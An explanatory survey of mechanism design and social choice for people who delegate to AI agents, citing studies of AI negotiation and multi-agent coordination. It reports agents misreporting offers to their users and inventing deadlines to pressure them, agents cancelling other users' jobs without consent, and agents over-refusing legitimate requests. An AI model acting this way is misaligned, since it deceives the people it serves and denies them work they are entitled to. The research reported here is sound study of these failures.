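# Mechanism design for principals who delegate to agents with differing preferences

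## Principals, agents and the game the agents play

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it, whereas ordinary game theory starts from the rules and predicts the play. The problem changes when the people who care about the result act through others instead of playing themselves. A principal is a party whose interests are at stake and who lets another party, the agent, act for it. The agent can be a human or a machine. For example, shareholders delegate to managers, litigants delegate to lawyers, and some people now delegate to software that bargains for them.

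### Two people, two agents and a bicycle

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small classified market that the company ran among 69 of its employees, with AI agents doing all the buying and selling. One employee, Celine, was selling a ten-year-old folding bike, and another, Rowan, wanted a bike. Celine's agent suggested $75, Rowan's offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Neither employee had any say after a short interview at the start.

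Suppose the bike is worth $40 to Celine and $80 to Rowan. Each of these values is a type, meaning something a participant privately knows. The default outcome, which occurs if the agents fail to agree, is that Celine keeps the bike and Rowan walks to work. The participation constraint requires that no one do worse by taking part than by staying out, so it rules out any price below $40 or above $80.

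Each agent can be candid about its principal's valuation or bluff. Two candid agents settle at $60, and each principal gains $20. An agent that bluffs against a candid one shifts the price by $10 in its principal's favour. Two bluffers settle at $60 three times in four and otherwise walk away, so each principal's expected gain is $15. The table lists Celine's gain first.

| | Rowan's agent is candid | Rowan's agent bluffs |
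|---|---|---|
| Celine's agent is candid | 20, 20 | 10, 30 |
| Celine's agent bluffs | 30, 10 | 15, 15 |

This is a delegation game, in which the agents choose the actions and the principals receive the payoffs. We assume for now that each agent wants exactly what its principal wants. Bluffing is then a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does, because the principal gets 30 instead of 20 if the other agent doesn't bluff, and 15 instead of 10 if it does. Both agents bluffing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, because an agent that stops bluffing while the other continues lowers its principal's payoff from 15 to 10. Yet moving from the bottom right corner to the top left would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Game theorists call a game with this pattern a prisoner's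 dilemma.

Welfare is a single number that measures how well a group does, by default the sum or average of the payoffs. The average is 15 when both agents bluff and 20 in each of the other three cells. It is the same for the even split as for the cells where one principal gets three times as much as the other, so taking account of how evenly payoffs are divided requires a different measure.

Suppose the marketplace replaces haggling with a rule. Each agent submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the bike sells at the midpoint. This is a mechanism, a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into an outcome and, where allowed, payments. If Celine's agent honestly reports $40 and the buyer's agent reports $80, the price is $60. But if Celine's agent reports $60 instead, the price rises to $70, so she gains $10 from the lie. The rule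 is therefore not incentive compatible, which would require honest reporting to be each participant's best choice.

A cruder rule does make honesty each agent's best strategy. The marketplace fixes the price at $60 beforehand and asks each agent only whether it will trade, so lying can only lose an agent a good deal or commit it to a bad one. But the rule also blocks some worthwhile trades. If the bike is worth $65 to Celine and $80 to Rowan, both would gain from a sale at $70, but Celine won't sell at $60. Designers accept such missed trades partly because of the revelation principle, a theorem that lets them consider only mechanisms that make honesty optimal without missing a better one.

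### Who works for whom

The first case is a single principal with several agents, such as a firm with its staff. The principal sees results but cannot observe an agent's effort or action, and so cannot pay for it directly. Economists call this moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold miner. A miner who works hard has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 worth of gold and a one-third chance of finding $500 worth. If the miner slacks, the odds are reversed. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, the owner sees no reason to pay anything, and expected profit is $1,000.

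A contract, a binding rule that sets payments or actions based on what can later be observed, does better. The owner promises $100 for a rich find and nothing for a poor one, which gives the miner enough reason to make the effort and raises expected profit to about $1,433. If ten miners work one seam, however, the owner sees only the total, and each miner can leave the digging to the other nine. The design problem is then how to pay individuals for a joint result. Rauba and colleagues argue that this problem also arises when one AI agent supervises others, because each subordinate has read material that the supervisor has not.

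Several principals may also share an agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes principals who choose to share one, such as manufacturers who sell through the same broker, from principals who have no choice, such as state and federal governments that both tax one firm. The arrangement is fairly common. Agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion of American wholesale trade in the 1972 census. Each principal announces its rewards without consulting the others, and the agent responds to the total, so one principal can cancel another's bonus with a penalty. The designer has to stop the separate offers from working against each other.

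Celine and Rowan's case differs again because each has their own agent. Nobody commands both agents or is responsible for the joint result, so the design problem is the game between the agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a shared agent. In one of its simulated settings, between 4 and 16 researchers wanted jobs run overnight on a computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everybody reached 64% of the best attainable value, compared with 30% when each researcher had their own agent and the agents could message each other. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%.

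The comparison is slightly biased towards the shared agent, because it received every user's request in one place and the simulated users could not offer it incentives to favour them, the way Bernheim and Whinston's principals do.

### Bad service and bad joint results

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish two ways in which delegation goes wrong and propose numerical measures for them. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would want, because it has other aims or lacks the skill. A cooperation failure occurs between the agents, and can happen even when each serves its principal faithfully.

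Control failures of the first sort occur in ordinary bargaining. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, some with a simulated user whom the agent could consult. When a user was present, the agent misled or pressured them in 14.3% of games. One agent told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another, in a game with no time limit, said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes. One AI model played the users and another judged the transcripts, so the exact rate deserves some caution. More troubling, the misconduct did not correlate with the payout, so a principal who looks only at the final price will not find it.

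An agent's lack of skill is no easier for the principal to see. In some runs of its market, Anthropic randomly assigned agents to a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger model sold the folding bike for $65, while the weaker one sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across all items that sold at least twice, a stronger selling agent brought in $2.68 more on average, and the median price in the market was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for the stronger model and 4.06 for the weaker, on a scale where 4 is even-handed.

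Sourbut and colleagues illustrate cooperation failures with two self-driving cars that each choose between an autobahn and a beach road. The autobahn is worth 6 to a car and the beach road 2, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both take the autobahn and by 2 if both take the beach road. The autobahn is dominant because it gives a car 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the autobahn, and 6 instead of 0 if the other takes the beach road. Both cars therefore take the autobahn and get 3 each, although splitting up would give them 6 and 2, an average of 4.

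Unlike the bluffing agents, the cars have no Pareto improvement available, because whichever car goes to the beach loses 1. Payments make one possible, because the car on the autobahn can pay 2 to the other car, which leaves both with 4.

Better control does not solve this problem. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays without error, the shortfall in the principals' welfare can be arbitrarily large in a game's only equilibrium. In the bicycle game, better control makes both principals worse off. An agent too scrupulous to bluff would be a control failure from Rowan's point of view, but if both agents refused to bluff, Rowan and Celine would each be $5 better off.

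A group of agents can do badly for several reasons, so a poor result is rather weak evidence about what failed. The results of Paliskara and colleagues, for example, only partly fit a prisoner's dilemma with more players. The GPT and Qwen models did act greedily, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. But in the Sonnet 5 teams, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, which looks more like everyone waiting for somebody else than like greed. In a simulated clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar, a few plain instructions raised the success of the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the shared agent's 84.3%, even though no one's incentives had changed.

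### What a designer can change

The designer may be a principal, all the principals together, a trading platform or a regulator. Textbook models assume that a designer exists. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, a call for research proposals, encourages applicants to name the institution that would fill this role. In many meetings between strangers' agents, it is not obvious which institution that would be. The designer has six kinds of instrument.

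- Pay changes what an outcome is worth to someone, as when the car on the autobahn compensates the car on the beach road.
- Limits on choice take moves away, so that Rowan might forbid the agent to go above $70 and leave the rest to its judgement.
- The agents' aims are themselves open to choice, since a principal can appoint an agent that cares about something besides the principal's payoff, such as telling the truth.
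- Information changes what the agents know when they move, and Paliskara and colleagues got better results in one setting from a check that made each agent read its peers' messages before committing.
- A mediator is a third party that advises players, pays them, limits their choices or acts for those who let it, and in the version that *CoopEval* (2026) uses to test AI agents, it sees how many players have handed over their move and then plays one action for all of them.
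- Binding agreements let the parties restrict themselves, for instance through a contract under which either side forfeits $15 for a proven bluff.

The mediator can fix the problem in the bicycle game without any money. It plays candidly if both agents hand over their move, and bluffs for the one that does if the other doesn't. If both hand over their move, each principal gets 20. An agent that backs out faces a bluffer and can secure at most 15. The forfeit also works if someone can prove the bluff, because it reduces the payoff from bluffing against a candid agent from 30 to 15.

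### Origins

According to the Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), mechanism theory began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages to each other or to a centre, and a rule set in advance assigns an outcome to every combination of messages. Until then economists had mostly asked when markets work well. Hurwicz's definition let them compare a market with any other institution. He added the idea of incentive compatibility in 1972 and shared the 2007 economics prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

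Thomas Schelling came to delegation through his work on bargaining. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 won't convince the seller. But if the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller must take the offer or lose the sale. Schelling called such a device a commitment, meaning a promise or restriction that the party making it cannot later undo. An agent can provide one through instructions that nobody can change in time, or through its own incentives. An insurance company, for example, can threaten a lawsuit more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in future accidents.

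Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives a numerical example of the second method. A player who moves second would get only 1, because the opponent can predict that player's best reply. If the player irrevocably hands the move to a third person whose own payoffs favour a different reply, the opponent foresees this and changes course. The outcome is then worth 5 to the player, or 3 after financing the third person's share of 2. The agent is useful here because its preferences differ from the principal's, which is in tension with the idea that a good agent should share its principal's preferences.

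The other side can appoint agents too. Schelling noted in the 1956 essay that if two parties each commit themselves by letter, unaware that the other has done the same, they may be bound to incompatible positions and make no sale. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) accordingly models the choice of agent as a game in which two people each pick an AI agent from those available and a regulator, anticipating their picks, sets the rules of the market.

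## Finding out why delegated play goes wrong

Different causes of a poor result need different remedies. If two cars are stuck in a jam because their passengers' wishes conflict, one passenger can pay the other to take another road. Payment won't help if the cause is that one car misjudges its passenger's preferences, because the car itself needs correcting. Sourbut and colleagues therefore split both control failures and cooperation failures by whether the problem lies in the agents' preferences or their capabilities, which gives four measures.

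### Two cars and two passengers

In the full version of the autobahn example, the passengers have their own payoffs, which are what a designer cares about. Each pair below lists the first car or passenger first.

| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beach road | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
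| Beach road | Beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

In equilibrium both cars take the autobahn and average 3, while the best attainable average is 4. The ideal is 6, the average if each car got its favourite outcome, but this is unattainable because each car's favourite is to have the autobahn to itself.

The passengers' situation is different because their wishes don't conflict. The equilibrium gives them 2 and 3. But the first passenger likes the beach road, and if the first car takes it while the second takes the autobahn, the passengers get 4 and 6, the best outcome for each of them. If the first car adopted its passenger's preferences, it would take the beach road, because that gives 4 instead of 2. The second car would stay on the autobahn, and nobody would need to negotiate or pay.

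Better cooperation between the cars would be a less reliable remedy, because the two ways of splitting up are equally good for the cars but give the passengers different averages, 3 in one case and 5 in the other.

### The four measures

Payoffs need rescaling before comparison, because doubling all of a car's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, leaves its preferences unchanged. In the worked example, Sourbut and colleagues subtract the midpoint between a party's best and worst payoffs, then divide by the largest absolute value that remains. Everyone's payoffs then run from −1 to 1. The divisor, which measures how much the party has at stake, is 3 for both cars and the second passenger, and 1 for the first passenger, whose payoffs vary between 2 and 4.

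Individual alignment compares an agent's preferences with its principal's:

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between their rescaled payoffs)

In the worked example, the distance is the largest gap in any outcome. The first car and its passenger differ most when that car takes the beach road and the other the autobahn, which rates 1 for the passenger and −⅓ for the car. The gap is 4/3, so their alignment is 1/3. For the second pair it is 5/6. Identical preferences score 1 and opposite ones score 0. (This simple distance can also give 0 to preferences that are not quite opposite, so the experiments use one based on squared differences.)

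Individual capability is the share of the available payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do:

individual capability = (payoff obtained − worst available) ÷ (best available − worst available)

If the other car is on the autobahn, a car gets 3 by taking the autobahn too or 2 by going to the beach. A car that goes to the beach by mistake a tenth of the time averages 2.9 and scores 0.9. The measure uses the agent's own payoffs, so a car that skilfully pursues something its passenger dislikes still scores 1.

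Collective alignment compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the agents' joint welfare:

collective alignment = 1 − (average distance from the imaginary agent, weighted by stakes)

Each car is 2/3 away from the imaginary agent, so the cars' collective alignment is 1/3.

Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome their selfish incentives. Let B be the best attainable average payoff, E the average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and E′ the worst average that could result once the agents' individual mistakes are taken into account. If the agents can be relied on for an average of W, then:

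collective capability = (W − E′) ÷ (B − E)

Two cars that make no mistakes and always meet on the autobahn score (3 − 3) ÷ (4 − 3) = 0. If they split up on half their trips, they average 3.5 and score 0.5. The score is the same whether they do this through promises, messages or a traffic rule.

The four measures are independent, in the sense that a game can combine any value of one with any values of the others.

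### Calibration and the bound on losses

Even perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability don't guarantee the principals the highest welfare. Suppose two assistants book a shared taxi for Ann and Bob. Leaving early is worth $4 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and leaving late is worth $6 to Bob and nothing to Ann. Each assistant ranks the options as its principal does, but Ann's counts each dollar as three points, while Bob's counts it as one. If the assistants maximise their combined points, they book the early taxi, which scores 12 against 6, although the late one is worth $2 more to Ann and Bob in total.

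Sourbut and colleagues call the missing property calibration. It requires the ratio of the principal's stake to the agent's stake to be the same for every principal-agent pair, so that the agents weight the parties as the measure of the principals' welfare does. Without calibration, they prove only that perfectly aligned and capable agents reach an outcome that allows no Pareto improvement. The early taxi is such an outcome, since Bob cannot gain unless Ann loses. Measuring the agents cannot settle how much weight each principal deserves.

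Their main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss, meaning the gap between their best attainable average payoff and the one they get:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(E − E′) + r(1 − CC)(B − E) + R

Here n is the number of principals, sᵢ is principal i's stake, IAᵢ is individual alignment and CC is collective capability. K is a constant that depends on the choice of distance and equals 1 in the worked example. The number r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' and must lie between the smallest and largest ratio of a principal's stake to its agent's. For the cars, the smallest and largest ratios are 1/3 and 1. Dividing the passengers' total stake of 4 by the cars' total of 6 gives r = 2/3.

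The remainder R accounts for poor calibration. For each pair, take the principal's stake minus r times the agent's stake, and multiply by how much the agent's rescaled payoff would rise if play moved to the principals' best outcome. R is the average of these products. It is zero if the agents are calibrated, and a suitable r also makes it zero if they all have the same preferences. Applied to two cars that make no mistakes and don't cooperate, the formula gives these figures:

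| Source of loss | Term | Value for the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Agents want something else | (4K/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) | 2.33 |
| Agents make mistakes | r(E − E′) | 0 |
| Agents fail to cooperate | r(1 − CC)(B − E) | 0.67 |
| Agents weight the parties wrongly | R | 0.67 |

The bound totals 3.67, while the passengers lose 2.5. The most they could lose is 3.5, when both cars take the beach road, so the bound rules out no outcome here. It is more useful as a checklist. The largest entry is misalignment, and fixing that fault is what would give both passengers their favourite outcome.

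Collective alignment also bounds the gap between the ideal and the best attainable average. This gap is at most K times the agents' average stake times (1 − collective alignment). For the cars, the bound is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which equals the gap between 6 and 4.

### Why perfect control can fail

Sourbut and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma to prove that principals can lose almost all of the payoff available to them even when their agents are faithful and make no errors. Two cooperating agents get 0.99 each and two defecting agents get 0.01 each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting earns an agent 0.01 more than cooperating, whatever the other agent does, so two faithful agents both defect. Each gets 0.01 instead of 0.99, and the principals lose 98% of the range between the worst and the ideal payoff.

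The principals lose more when the gain from defecting is smaller. If that gain is only 0.001, and the other payoffs change to match, the principals lose 99.8% of the range.

Similar preferences don't prevent this either. In the traveller's dilemma, two people claim compensation for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim, then adds a small bonus for whoever claimed less and deducts a small penalty from the other. Each traveller therefore wants to claim slightly less than the other, and in the only equilibrium both claim the minimum. As the number of possible claims grows, the travellers' preferences become almost identical, yet their loss in this equilibrium approaches the whole range of possible payoffs.

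Small mistakes can do just as much harm. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game whose only equilibrium gives everyone the ideal payoff, but two agents can get stuck near the worst payoff because neither would gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy alone. In the car game, however, mistakes help. If the second car takes the beach road by mistake 30% of the time, the cars' average payoff rises from 3 to 3.3.

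### Measuring the causes from play

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure at a time, held the others at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the researchers attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the bound became looser. Random games are a fair check on the algebra, but they give little evidence about which failure is most common in practice.

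A designer also has to estimate the measures from limited observations. In tests on 100 random games, some with 10,000 outcomes, alignment was far easier to infer than capability. Every observed outcome gives another pair of payoffs to compare, whereas capability depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't. Sourbut and colleagues could derive only upper limits on capability, even after assuming that payoffs are never negative and that the observer sees the agents act both alone and together.

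The framework is also limited to cases where each principal has exactly one agent and takes no action personally, and where everyone moves once. The four definitions require known payoffs, but a company deploying AI agents rarely knows them, so in practice diagnosis relies mostly on experiments that change one thing at a time.

Paliskara and colleagues did this in their simulated clinic, where teams of agents often failed to get urgent patients a same-day appointment. In half the scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, so missing information could have caused the failures. But among the patients whom the Claude Opus 5 teams failed in those scenarios, some agent eventually held all the facts in 80% of cases, and the agent handling the patient held them at its last action in 57%. The agents usually booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

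The Opus 5 teams' success rate across the clinic scenarios rose from 69.5% to 81.0% when agents could no longer message each other directly but could still read shared patient notes, so more communication would have been the wrong remedy for them. It might have helped the Claude Sonnet 5 teams more, because a single agent had all the facts at some point for only 47% of the patients those teams failed.

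The diagnosis was different when four agents shared a queue for merging software fixes before a deadline. Teams of Opus 5 agents merged 81% of the attainable value, while one agent serving everybody merged 92%. Telling every agent the release manager's order of priority raised the teams' share to about 97%, so the agents could evidently coordinate once they shared a ranking of whose work mattered most.

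### Bargaining agents against a known solution

If theorists have already solved a game, an observer knows what capable agents would have achieved. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used such a game to test nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and each round of delay shrinks both payoffs.

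The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows the plan that is best given its beliefs and updates those beliefs sensibly as offers arrive. In equilibrium, the parties agree after 1.25 rounds on average. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds. After the penalty for delay, they kept 66.2% of the surplus, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the penalty as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses from delay, because two programs can exchange offers in seconds.

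The opening offers explain much of the delay. In equilibrium, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts immediately and a low-demand buyer counters, so the reply reveals the buyer's type. The models instead opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suits neither buyer.

Delay sometimes helped the principal, however. As a seller facing the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 took 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, but it gave up only 35.2% of the surplus, compared with 52.3% for GPT-5-mini.

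Accepting a contract that loses money for one's own side is a clearer failure of individual capability, because the prompts told agents to reject such contracts. The weakest models from each company accepted them in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6% and the strongest in none. Most of these contracts came from two models that do not reason step by step before answering, GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the study, but a firm that still uses a cheap model can guard against this error by having ordinary software check that a contract is profitable before anyone signs.

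The split of the surplus between buyer and seller depended on which company had made the agents. When a model faced a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Average welfare doesn't measure this split, but it can matter more to a seller than efficiency does. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept just 21% of the surplus when selling to Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

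Liang and Xu also varied what an agent believed about its principal's patience while keeping the principal's real cost of delay fixed. When that cost was low, buyers using five of the nine models earned more on average by understating their patience to their agents, even though bargaining theory treats patience as a strength. Sellers did best with the truth for all nine models. The buyers' gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers picked the best setting after seeing the results. Still, a principal can evidently profit from misleading its own agent, and *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much it can gain.

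### Leaks and manipulation

An agent can also fail its principal by telling the other side too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent that is selling a used car for $15,000 and, when the buyer asks, reveals that the lowest acceptable price is $12,000. An agent that refused to talk would also fail its principal, so their test also includes legitimate requests from the principal, such as summarising the principal's own notes.

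Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine failed the principal in at most 19.5% of cases and three in at least 53.6%. Those three leaked very little and failed almost entirely by refusing things they should have done, so a designer who measured only leaks would have picked the wrong agents. Li and Shi argue that there is a tradeoff between leaking and refusing too much, and that none of their remedies avoids it.

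*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of 10,298 cases, including rent negotiations, consumer disputes and financial advice. One measure is leakage, the share of the principal's secrets that the other side can recover from a reply, weighted by how damaging each secret is. If an agent reveals a budget with weight 3 and hides a preference with weight 1, leakage is 75%. In a separate set of cases, the agent must choose between options after someone has planted misleading evidence, such as fake reviews or invented deadlines. A choice counts as correct if the legitimate evidence supports it.

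They then trained three small models to do better. Each model drafts several replies, and a second model that has not seen the secrets tries to reconstruct them from each reply. Training reinforces the replies with the highest scores, where the score is progress on the task minus half the leakage. The arrows in the table show the change from before to after training.

| Model | Leakage | Correct decisions |
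|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (not trained for this) | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (not trained for this) | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 19.0% | 53.7% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% → 5.6% | 58.6% → 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% → 13.0% | 51.6% → 80.5% |

The trained models also made between 5 and 11 percentage points more progress on the negotiating tasks, so they had not just learned to keep quiet. On Li and Shi's own test, the trained Qwen3-4B leaked less and refused less than their larger trained model, which suggests that the trade-off is less rigid than they thought. Improving general ability did not have the same effect. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on school mathematics, it got better at mathematics but worse at both keeping secrets and resisting manipulation.

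The remaining leaks look more like clumsiness than disloyalty. One agent, asking a removal company for a quote, volunteered "our budget of $4,200". In another run with the same prompt, it left out the budget and gave more of the details needed for a quote. The test covers only a single reply, and an opponent who can rephrase a question and combine hints over a long conversation would presumably learn more.

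Wrong decisions are harder to diagnose. In a sample of 100 replies from the trained Marin-8B, 19 reached the wrong decision while citing legitimate evidence and only 3 did so on unsupported grounds, so most of the errors may come from faulty reasoning rather than manipulation. Huang and colleagues cannot fully separate the two because they did not record what each agent would have chosen without the planted evidence.

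## Choosing the outcome the agents should aim for

Once principals know why their agents fall short, they still have to decide what the agents should achieve instead. This choice was easy for the two car passengers because the same outcome was best for both. More often, principals prefer different outcomes. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. Its main results show what principals must give up, or learn about each other, to agree on an outcome.

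### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three friends each have a software agent, and the agents must book one group trip to Athens, Berlin or Cairo. The first friend ranks the cities in that order. The second prefers Berlin, then Cairo, then Athens, and the third prefers Cairo, then Athens, then Berlin. Two of the three prefer Athens to Berlin, two prefer Berlin to Cairo, and two prefer Cairo to Athens, so the majority preferences form a cycle. If the agents vote on Athens against Berlin and then on the winner against Cairo, the group goes to Cairo. If they start with Berlin against Cairo, the group goes to Athens, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the destination.

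The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a procedure that turns everyone's rankings into a collective ranking and meets five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
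- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

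With two or more people and at least three options, no procedure meets all five.

Every procedure therefore gives something up, and majority voting gives up the ordering. A points system always produces an ordering but gives up independence. Say five friends award 2 points to their favourite city, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three rank Athens first, Berlin second and Cairo last, while two rank Berlin first, Cairo second and Athens last. Berlin wins by 7 points to 6. If the two Berlin supporters now go off Cairo and move it to last place, Athens wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about Athens and Berlin. (This also gives people a reason to misreport their rankings.)

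The theorem is less of a problem when principals know something about each other's preferences in advance. If the options lie along a line, as thermostat settings do, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting never produces a cycle. The other way to avoid the problem is to use more information than rankings contain.

### Adding up strengths of preference

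Arrow deliberately left out strengths of preference. He thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, a number for how strongly they want something, to another's. John Harsanyi argued the opposite in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, when the idea of welfare as a sum of utilities had fallen out of favour with economists.

Lotteries can measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Suppose Theo is planning a trip, and he likes Cairo best and staying at home least. If a guaranteed trip to Berlin is exactly as good for him as a 5/6 chance of Cairo and a 1/6 chance of staying at home, then on a scale with home at 0 and Cairo at 6, Berlin gets 5. Economists call such numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

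As Greaves states it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem gives three conditions under which a group must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Each individual's ranking of lotteries must obey expected utility theory, and so must the group's. The group's ranking must also satisfy a Pareto condition: a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good for the group, and it is strictly better for the group if it is also strictly better for someone.

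If two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes the group indifferent between them, so the group's utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. For the group and for each individual, a lottery's utility is the average over its possible outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities preserves those averages. The Pareto condition also makes the weights positive.

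However, the theorem does not determine the size of the weights. Theo would make the same choices between lotteries if he scored Cairo at 18 and Berlin at 15, so his choices cannot show whether one of his points should count for as much as one of Mina's. Someone has to compare the two people directly. Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, though many economists reject them. He draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. In principle, that would give everyone a common unit, but it's hard to see how two companies negotiating through software would measure it.

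Amartya Sen and John Weymark made a different objection, that these utilities may not measure well-being at all. Theo's score for Berlin might be high because he likes it nearly as much as Cairo, or because he hates the risk of staying at home. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out one precise quantity, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise in his own way. If that's right, principals can use lotteries to measure well-being, but doing so is a choice about what the word means.

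People who value equality can also reject the Pareto condition. Suppose Mina and Theo can either take a trip worth 6 to each of them or toss a coin between two other trips, one worth 12 to Mina and 3 to Theo, and the other worth 3 to Mina and 12 to Theo. Each expects 7.5 from the toss, so Harsanyi's group must prefer it. Someone who values equality might still prefer the first trip, because the toss always leaves one traveller with 12 and the other with 3.

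### Four rules for one trip

Mina and Theo have scored the three cities, with staying at home at 0 for both. Athens is worth 12 to her and 3 to him, Berlin 8 and 5, and Cairo 6 and 6. They will choose one city without using a lottery. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) tabulates four welfare functions that agents could maximise together, and the table below applies them to the trip.

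| Rule | Score to maximise | Athens (12, 3) | Berlin (8, 5) | Cairo (6, 6) | Choice | Choice if Theo's points triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Total payoff | 15 | 13 | 12 | Athens | Cairo |
| Nash product | One party's gain times the other's | 36 | 40 | 36 | Berlin | Berlin |
| Worst-off | Smaller gain | 3 | 5 | 6 | Cairo | Athens |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Smaller share of best possible gain | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | Berlin | Berlin |

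Gains are measured from the default outcome, which here is staying at home. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution aims to give both parties the same share of the largest gain each could get, which is 12 for Mina and 6 for Theo. No city does this exactly, so the table uses the smaller of each city's two shares.

Tripling Theo's points doesn't change his preferences, but it changes the choice under the sum rule from Athens to Cairo and under the worst-off rule from Cairo to Athens, because both rules compare his points with Mina's. Poor calibration caused the same problem when the assistants booked the taxi. The Nash product triples for every city, so Berlin still has the highest, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares don't change.

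The Nash product avoids comparing people by measuring each person's gains from the default outcome, so the choice depends heavily on that default. Suppose Theo could take a trip alone that is worth 3 to him. His gains fall to 0, 2 and 3, the products become 0, 16 and 18, and the choice moves from Berlin to Cairo. The ranking of Berlin and Cairo therefore depends on another alternative, which violates Arrow's independence condition. The dependence on the default also gives each party a reason to improve its own fallback or spoil the other's. For AI agents, Clifton suggests two candidates for the default: the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does, or an estimate of what the agents would get if each learned independently. These can differ, and the parties may well argue about which to use.

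All four rules treat the parties impartially and choose Pareto-optimal outcomes. Under the usual assumption that the parties can randomise between outcomes, the rules differ in other properties.

| Property | Sum | Nash | Worst-off | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change of units makes no difference | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Removing an option that the rule would not choose makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
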